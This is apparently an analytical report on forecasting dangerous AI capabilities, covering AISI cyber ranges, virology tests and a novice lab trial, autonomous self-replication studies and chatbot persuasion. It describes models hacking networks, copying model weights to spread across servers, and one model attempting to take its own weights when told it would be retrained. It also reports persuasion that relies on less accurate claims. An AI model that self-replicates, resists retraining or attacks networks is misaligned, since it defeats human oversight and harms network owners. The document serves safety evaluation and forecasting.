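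AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack.

The average number of steps completed was useful because it rose before any model finished the attack, but it also made the danger look closer than it was. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, averages of 16 and 22 would imply success in about 22% and 46% of attempts. The models succeeded in 0 out of 10 and 3 out of 10. This shortfall is what we would expect if some of the later steps were harder than the rest, though with so few attempts, chance could account for much of it.

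The second range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck on the ordinary computer systems that came first.

About a month later, in May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had passed that limit. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. With only ten attempts per checkpoint, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but the first success on Cooling Tower is harder to attribute to luck. AISI concluded that notable jumps don't always require a new model, which complicates trend lines that give each model a single release date.

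| Range | Results published | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
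| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

### "Zero Energy"

AISI had warned in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and it began building harder ones. The hardest so far is "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The network follows many recommended security practices. Its builders did not deliberately include a route for attackers, so a model had to find one they didn't know about.

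AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models took control of the research network in every run that finished. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. AISI gave the models an objective but no hints. It saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier ranges.

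Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The median run by GPT-6 Astra, released less than three months earlier, took 42.6 hours and cost $429, more than two and a half times as much on both measures. The range was saturated by success rate the first time AISI used it, but time and cost still separate the two models.

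Many news reports compared the fastest run, which took five hours, with the five months AISI spent building the range. This is a poor measure of difficulty because building a secure network and breaking into one are different jobs. The time a human attacker would need to break in would be a better comparison.

The more serious problem is that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as a position of "assumed compromise", meaning that the test began as if an intruder had already got past the outer defences. The result therefore doesn't show that the models could have broken into the network from outside. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from inside and from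 outside the network separately.

The error was in the network itself, so GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same advantage and failed anyway. If so, the comparison between the models is still valid, even though the test was easier than planned.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* lists further limitations of the test from the technical report. OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were off. The range had automated protection on its machines but no human or AI security team to respond to an intrusion. One of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that intruders often exploit, so it could be either easier or harder to attack than a typical company's network.

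AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is a fair description of the models' abilities, since better software tools, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve the results. The models could still do worse against a real company, where a security team might notice the attack in its first hour. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warns against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-secured organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, because many have weaker security than the simulation.

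The change from no successes to 23 out of 23 also exaggerates how much the models improved, because a single network is close to an all-or-nothing test. Scores rose more gradually on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which consists of several complete attacks. Epoch's figures include 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), 29% for Mythos Preview and 37% for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026). Irregular then measured 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's score is a large gain over two months, but the model still failed about four in ten attempts.

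### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks, has a "High" and a "Critical" level for hacking ability. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

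OpenAI rated its models up to and including GPT-5.6 Sol as High. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical for its next model. GPT-6 Astra became the first model rated Critical on 3 September, and GPT-6.2 Astra received the same rating in November. AISI says its results support both ratings.

Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second criterion. The models were given only a broad goal and had to work out their own approach to a network that was well defended except that it had no security team. The evidence from outside testers is weaker for the first criterion, since GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's Elite problems and fewer than half of the hard ones. A model has to meet only one criterion, so the weaker evidence doesn't contradict the rating.

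No one could have used any of the trend lines to predict when the change from High to Critical would happen, because OpenAI's definition, like Karnofsky's tripwires, doesn't correspond to any point on AISI's scale of minutes and hours.

A model's rating reflects what it can do without the safeguards added to the public version. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get around those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may therefore have been harder to misuse in practice despite being more capable, at least for people unwilling to make many attempts.

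### What someone could have forecast

The direction of progress was visible well before 2026. AISI's apprentice-level scores had been rising since 2023, Peters had published a doubling time of about five months in mid-2025, and the British government had endorsed an estimate of eight months that December. Anyone who had read these findings would have expected AI to become substantially better at hacking within a year or two.

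The trend lines were much less useful for predicting how much models would improve, or when. Extending AISI's line from Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon gives an eight-hour horizon around August 2027 if the doubling time is 4.7 months, and around the start of 2029 if it is 8 months. Mythos Preview was solving AISI's eight-hour tasks in April 2026. Even if testing it on more tasks of that length lowered its success rate a good deal, it would still be far ahead of both dates.

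AISI was surprised, even though it had better data than almost anyone. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, on the Romanian site cursdeguvernare.ro, adds that AISI said progress in 2026 had outpaced its forecasts even though it kept raising them during the year.

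These statements matter more than ordinary surprise because AISI had been measuring the skill for three years and knew about the acceleration. The prediction about Zero Energy also had a clear deadline and outcome, but the setup error removed the first stage of the attack, so the models never faced exactly the test that the prediction was about. Neither de Zoete's remark nor the Romanian report gives numbers or probabilities for the repeatedly raised forecasts, so they show that AISI's forecasts were too low, but not by how much.

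AISI now sees no evidence that the acceleration in hacking ability will slow, and the NCSC has made a new, testable forecast about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Haigh expects these models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, because AISI estimates that they lag the frontier by four to six months. AISI's 2025 tests had found a lag of six to ten months, and Lyptus independently measured 5.7 months for one Chinese model, GLM-5. Astra was released in September 2026, so with a lag of four to six months, open-weight models would catch up to it between January and March 2027. However, AISI warned with its earlier estimate of the lag that it did not know whether open-weight models would reproduce the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly as they had reproduced the steadier progress before them.

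## Biology: written tests and a controlled laboratory trial

Researchers can test a model's hacking ability by letting it attack a simulated network, but nobody can safely test biological weapons that way, so researchers use substitutes. Most are written tests of the knowledge behind laboratory work. A few are trials in which untrained people attempt harmless laboratory tasks, with AI available to only some of the participants. These trials measure uplift, which is how much access to an AI model improves people's performance. In 2025, AI did much better on a leading written test than forecasters had expected, but it helped novices in the laboratory much less than expected.

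### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Center for AI Safety and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 expert virologists helped develop its 322 multiple-choice questions, many of which include images. The questions cover practical laboratory problems, often ones the virologists had faced in their own experiments, and the answers are hard to find with a web search.

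*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the format, which is harder than ordinary multiple choice. Each question has between 4 and 10 statements, and the person or model has to pick out all the true ones. Guessing rarely works, but scores can rise steeply with small gains in accuracy on each statement, for the reason Schaeffer and colleagues gave. Someone who judges each of seven statements independently with 80% accuracy gets the whole question right 21% of the time, and with 90% accuracy, 48% of the time.

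The human baseline comes from virologists who answered questions in their own sub-fields that they had not helped to write or review. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the experts' score on the questions without images as 21.1%, and the size of the full test as 279 questions rather than 322. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally have more time and could ask colleagues, so a model that beats this baseline is not necessarily more useful than a virologist.

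By this measure, GPT-4o did better than 53% of the experts, Gemini 1.5 Pro better than 67%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75%, o1 89% and o3 95%. AI Frontiers argues that this should not have surprised anyone, because models had been improving steadily in every science. That is a fair point about general ability, but the test was new, so nobody could have watched these scores rise during 2024. The percentile scale is also nearly useless for following later models, since o3 already scored close to the top.

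The same commentary claims that publicly available models with these skills increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude", because they could give hundreds of millions of people what only a few hundred top virologists had before. A written test can't check the assumption behind this claim, which is that a person who can consult such a model can do roughly what a virologist can.

### Longer records from AISI

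AISI has followed biology and chemistry for longer, using two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions. In 2022, models scored about 40% lower than the biology experts. They passed the experts in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best scored about 60% higher, or roughly 61% of the available marks.

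In mid-2024, a model beat the experts for the first time on questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment. By the end of 2025, every frontier model that AISI tested beat them, and the best scored almost 90% higher than the experts' score of 44%. On questions that included photographs, for example of laboratory equipment or bacterial colonies, models remained far below a PhD student's standard until mid-2025 and then overtook the experts on these questions too.

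Models passed experts on written tests in a fairly regular sequence, first on knowledge, then on troubleshooting, and then on troubleshooting with images. In 2024, it would have been reasonable to expect the sequence to continue. But these scores can saturate too, because if experts get 44%, even a perfect score is only 127% better.

AISI also tested whether models could write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. It first saw models write feasible ones in late 2024, and confirmed in a laboratory that some of them were feasible. In a separate study, non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as non-experts using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The difference in success rates is smaller than the ratio of odds may suggest. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean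 a success rate of 54% with AI, which is 2.7 times as high.

Models were notably weak at designing plasmids, the small circles of DNA that laboratories use in genetic engineering. They could find the DNA sequences they needed but struggled to put the whole design together.

Newer tests increasingly measure how well AI makes the decisions of a working scientist, rather than how well it answers questions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) uses 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects. For each decision, an AI agent receives everything known at that point and chooses the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next step, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The criteria are based on the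 original laboratory's decisions. Another good scientist might have decided differently, so a human might also score well below 100%.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test built for a similar reason. Its 100 tasks use raw data from routine experiments, because the tidy charts and images in scientific papers may leave out the failures and contradictions of ordinary laboratory work. Both tests are too new to have a trend line.

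### A threshold that experts expected after 2030

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%. Participants also gave estimates that assumed AI had reached various levels of ability by early 2026. The median rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT.

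Most participants thought AI would not reach this level until after 2030. The researchers then worked with SecureBio to get scores from real teams and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

This is one of the clearest recorded errors about a dangerous capability. The forecasters had a fixed test, a defined threshold and a date, and the typical answer was wrong by at least five years. But much of the error was about what models could already do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, already did better than about three-quarters of individual virologists, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the experts as underestimating current models. If the experts had seen the 2024 scores, they would have needed to predict only a modest further improvement.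 The episode is therefore stronger evidence that nobody had measured the skill in time than that the skill was unpredictable.

A forecaster who learns that AI will pass a hard test years early will also infer that AI is improving quickly in general, which raises the estimate for other reasons. The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% therefore does not mean that passing the test would itself make an epidemic five times as likely. A fivefold increase is also much less than the "orders of magnitude" in the AI Frontiers commentary. The same experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

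### 153 novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI models that score well on written biology tests also help novices in the laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3. The companies' automatic filters for dangerous biology were off, so refusals were unlikely to explain a poor result.

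Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, but no instructions beyond the goal of each task. The three core tasks, out of five, were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together these model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

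Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily produce it, and the interval includes both a large drop in the success rate and a doubling of it.

The results for individual tasks look slightly better for AI in the paper and in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

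| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The largest gain was in cell culture, where the AI group also finished about six days sooner and typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, so this one result could be due to chance.

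They also split four of the tasks into smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps, all but the last step of assembling DNA. These steps are not independent evidence, because someone who fails an early step can't complete the later ones, so one early advantage can carry through a whole sequence. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Together, the results suggest that a small benefit is more likely than none and that a very large one is unlikely.

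### What the forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many novices would complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column of the table divides the second forecast by the first.

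| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' answers fell between those of the other two groups. The superforecasters were closest on both success rates, but even they greatly overestimated how often novices with AI would succeed. If the true rate had been 16%, as they forecast, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes only about once in 280 trials. Their forecast of 12% for the internet group was less clearly wrong, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes in a group of 76 about 9% of the time.

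The forecasts of uplift are harder to reject, because all three ratios in the table are inside the trial's confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial showed that forecasters had overestimated how many people with AI would finish, but not that they had overestimated AI's relative benefit. The virologists did best by this crude measure because they expected AI to make the smallest relative difference, though they vastly overestimated what novices could do in eight weeks. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues warn against firm conclusions about which type of expert forecasts better.

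The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them.

The earlier figure of 0.3% is also odd. By the time of this survey, o3 had already met the threshold that the experts in the first study had associated with a risk of 1.5%. Yet the new panel gave the same 0.3% that the first panel had given without assuming the threshold had been met, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The panels were different, and some members may not have known about o3's result. A threshold may also seem less alarming once a model has passed it and nothing terrible has followed. In any case, estimates of how much a test result would change the risk are a poor guide to how much people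 will change their minds when the result arrives.

### Why the written scores didn't carry over

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing something or watching it done. A model can explain how healthy cells look, but a novice still has to recognise them under a microscope. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This fits the idea that demonstrations teach practical skills better than text does.

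Tacit skill doesn't explain the results for individual tasks so well. Before the trial, people expected cell culture to depend heavily on it, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, and AI seemed to help most with that task. AI helped least with assembling DNA, even though that task begins with a problem a person can solve entirely on a computer.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, looked into this in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reading the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right DNA fragments, but many of them had asked for a mix of right and wrong fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 used the correct fragments in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable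 method. Twelve of these 29 (41%) succeeded, whereas the original count of 56 had made it appear that almost four-fifths of participants failed at the hands-on work.

The 41% may be too high an estimate for everyone else, because people who chose correctly were probably more careful or more able. Still, models that outscored virologists on the VCT gave novices wrong advice about a computational problem, so part of the gap between the test scores and the trial results was a difference between kinds of intellectual task. AISI's finding about plasmid design had pointed to the same weakness.

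How people used the models mattered too. A virologist would notice many bad answers that a novice may miss, and Hong and colleagues suggest that this is one reason tests with expert questions overstate the help novices receive. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. The AI group ordered their first materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to order the right ones. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

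Finally, the trial had too few successes to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

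These reasons help explain how forecasts could predict slower progress than occurred on the test and faster progress than occurred on uplift. A forecaster had to judge only the model to predict a VCT score, but predicting uplift also meant judging whether novices would ask good questions, notice mistakes and work well with their hands. These abilities don't necessarily improve when a new model comes out.

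### Uplift on written work, and other laboratory studies

Results on written tests and in the laboratory differ even when the models are nearly the same. Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems with or without access to models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat the experts on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. However, the experts had at most half an hour per question, and only ten novices answered the written questions, each alternating between working with and without AI. The models alone often did better than novices using them, so people didn't get the full benefit of a model's ability even when they only had to produce a written answer.

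Earlier studies had found less uplift from AI. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a RAND experiment in which 45 people planned hypothetical attacks, and the teams with AI did not score significantly better than those with only the internet. The tasks differed too much from later ones for the results to form a trend line, but measured uplift on written work went from undetectable in 2024 to large in 2025. Measured uplift in laboratory work could rise in the same way, but later.

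Other laboratory studies don't settle the question. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which Los Alamos National Laboratory staff with no laboratory experience attempted a basic genetic engineering task, using either an AI reasoning model or only the internet. Hong and colleagues report that such pilots had ten participants or fewer, which is enough to detect only a very large effect.

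AISI was more positive, reporting in December 2025 that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But without a success rate for novices who had only the internet, it is hard to tell from the first finding how much AI helped. The second could arise because motivated people both use AI more and try harder. Active Site's trial found no clear link between heavier use and success in cell culture, but its estimate was too uncertain to contradict AISI's second finding.

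The best reason to expect a different result today is that the models have improved. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and that they cope better with badly written questions. That removes one known obstacle but not the others, and correct advice in a replayed conversation doesn't show that a novice would succeed in the laboratory. Even success there wouldn't show that a novice could make a weapon, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, used a harmless virus, and never required participants to join the tasks into one continuous project. But participants also had only eight weeks and could not study at home, limits that a determined attacker would not face.

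After seeing the trial's 2025 results, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Forecasters also said that if a repeat found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they would put the risk of a major outbreak at 0.7%, about twice their earlier estimate. A trial of the same size could detect a change that large, but it could barely test the 7% forecast. Even if the forecast were exactly right, a group of 77 could produce anywhere from two to ten successes by chance.

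## Self-replication and persuasion: risks with short trend records

AISI's hacking and biology scores cover models going back to 2022 or 2023, so readers can check whether new models follow the trend. The records are much shorter for two other abilities that worry safety researchers, self-replication and persuasion. Self-replication means that a model copies itself to new computers and keeps the copies running, which would make it hard to shut down. Persuasion means changing people's opinions, which anyone controlling a popular chatbot could attempt on a mass scale.

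### Self-replication as four separate skills

AISI's RepliBench benchmark tests the skills needed for self-replication one at a time. Its 20 groups of tasks cover getting a model's weights (the files that hold its parameters), getting computing power, installing the model on a new machine, and keeping it running there. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

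AISI's trend line uses 11 of the 20 groups. The best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. Few people could have followed this rise as it happened, because AISI published RepliBench only in 2025 and released the trend that December. If the scores kept rising in a straight line, they would reach 100% around the end of 2026, but that would show only that models had exhausted the benchmark.

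AISI reported that the best scores in the third quarter of 2025 were 84% for obtaining computing power, 80% for obtaining weights, 46% for installing a copy and 70% for keeping one running. To spread, a model would have to do all of these in sequence without anyone noticing. If one model had all four top scores and the stages were independent, it would succeed about 22% of the time. Raising the installation score to 90% would almost double that, to 42%. The tasks were simplified, and AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

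### Whole attempts in 2026

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told each model to break into a server through a flawed web application, find login details, and install a complete AI model there. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model.

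The table shows how far three Claude models got, leaving out attempts that they refused.

| Model | Release | Took control of server | Copied weights | Started the copy | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |

The last column jumps suddenly in early 2026, but the earlier columns show that Opus 4.5 had already made most of the progress on copying the weights and starting the software. Anyone who had run this test in November 2025 and looked at the intermediate steps would have known that one obstacle remained. But Air and colleagues published the whole series in May 2026, so it is a retrospective reconstruction. OpenAI's models followed a similar path. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 failed in all 132 of their attempts, then GPT-5.4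 succeeded in 12 of 36.

The servers were easy targets. Each had a single simple flaw and no defences, and the application stored the login details, which real applications rarely do. An attacker would also have to find vulnerable machines with chips powerful enough to run the model, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main bottleneck. But the models tested are now several releases behind the frontier. GPT-6 Astra has since taken over a much better defended network, so the newest models would probably do better on this test too.

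Open-weight models can fully copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in a third of the attempts it didn't refuse. In a separate demonstration, after a single instruction, it spread from one machine to three others across three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each new copy attacking the next machine.

The result also depends heavily on where the test starts. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the older Qwen2.5-32B replicated itself in 70% of attempts because the researchers had given it access to the target. Charting that figure with the newer models' results would make the ability appear to have declined.

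Forecasters also no longer have an obvious threshold whose date they could try to predict. Anthropic's safety policy originally listed autonomous replication as a threshold for stronger safeguards. A 2024 version downgraded it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds. OpenAI likewise moved it to a research category that doesn't delay releases. Over the same period, measured success at replication rose from almost nothing to a majority of attempts.

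### Persuasion depends more on training than on size

The largest persuasion study directly tests whether bigger models are more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average rating afterwards and the average rating of a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

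| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| A hundred times the training compute | 3.2 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model chooses the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

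The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, so the 3.5 points probably came from differences in later training. That is more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. If developers increased compute tenfold every two years, they would gain about 0.8 points a year from scale. A single update to an existing model therefore added what would take more than four years of scaling at that rate, and a trend line based on compute would not have predicted it.

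The effect of scale was clearest when the researchers gave every model the same post-training. Among models post-trained by different companies, a tenfold increase in compute added only 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. AISI, whose researchers took part in the study, later wrote that persuasiveness increases with scale for companies' models too, which is a stronger claim than this estimate supports. For example, Grok 3 had roughly 12 times the estimated compute of GPT-4o but was less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

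Personalisation, which many people fear most, never added more than one point to the shift in opinion. The models were most persuasive when they packed conversations with factual claims, but these claims were less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that combining the most effective methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

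Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, added a human comparison. They ran two experiments, in August and November 2025, with 19,145 participants in total, on two American issues, immigration and the minimum wage. They measured the change in the percentage of people who held the view the chatbot argued for, so their numbers aren't comparable with points on Hackenburg's scale. On immigration, chatbots raised that percentage by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a human campaign video. But the video lasted at most a minute, while a typical conversation had seven turns. The experiment shows that a chatbot can be more persuasive than a short advert, but it didn't test chatbots against skilled humans who had the same amount of time.

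Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their data allow a rough check of this conclusion, because Grok 4 was included in both experiments and can be used to compare results between them. The table uses the minimum-wage results, which are more precise.

| Company | Model in August 2025 | Effect | Lead over Grok 4 | Model in November 2025 | Effect | Lead over Grok 4 |
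|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.9 | 3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7 | 6.0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1 | 1.4 | Gemini 3 | 13.6 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 11.7 | −1.0 | GPT-5 | 14.5 | 3.8 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 12.7 | | Grok 4 | 10.7 | |

All three leads grew, which fits the conclusion. But the standard error of each increase is about 2.5 points, and a single low result for Grok 4 in November would have raised all three. The experiments also differed in design. The first used arguments for only one side of each issue, while the second used arguments for whichever side the participant opposed. The results are weak evidence of a rise over three months, and far too little to estimate a doubling time.

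Even methods that increase persuasion don't work the same way on every model. The instruction to use facts and evidence, which worked best in the British study, cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Results vary even more in tests without human participants. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could persuade other AI models. Of ten models, ByteDance's Doubao had the lowest success rate at reversing an attitude and the highest at changing a vote.

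It is unclear how much these effects matter outside a survey. In the one follow-up that Hackenburg and colleagues ran, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, so participants were not just being polite. But they doubt that people will have long political arguments with a chatbot without being paid. AISI estimates that 13% of eligible British voters used chatbots to research election topics in the week before the 2024 election. In its experiments, researching with AI changed belief in true and false claims by almost exactly the same amount as searching the web. But a chatbot that answers questions is very different from one instructed to win an argument.

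### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a model can do, and a tendency is how often it does something in given circumstances. A model might be able to copy itself but never do so unless someone asks. Trend lines for dangerous capabilities generally describe what models can do, but the harm also depends on their tendencies, at least when no human is directing them.

Researchers try to separate a model's ability from its willingness to comply. Air and colleagues leave refusals out of their success rates because a refusal shows little about ability. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 attempts, so its success rate was 33% by their measure but 15% of all attempts. Anthropic tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 could run a simulated covert influence campaign, using a version with reduced safety training. The public version might do worse simply because it refuses. Anthropic's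 *System Card* (2026) reports that the tested version was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

A model's tendencies can change greatly with circumstances. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without those documents. By late 2025, however, AISI had seen no model spontaneously try to replicate in its tests.

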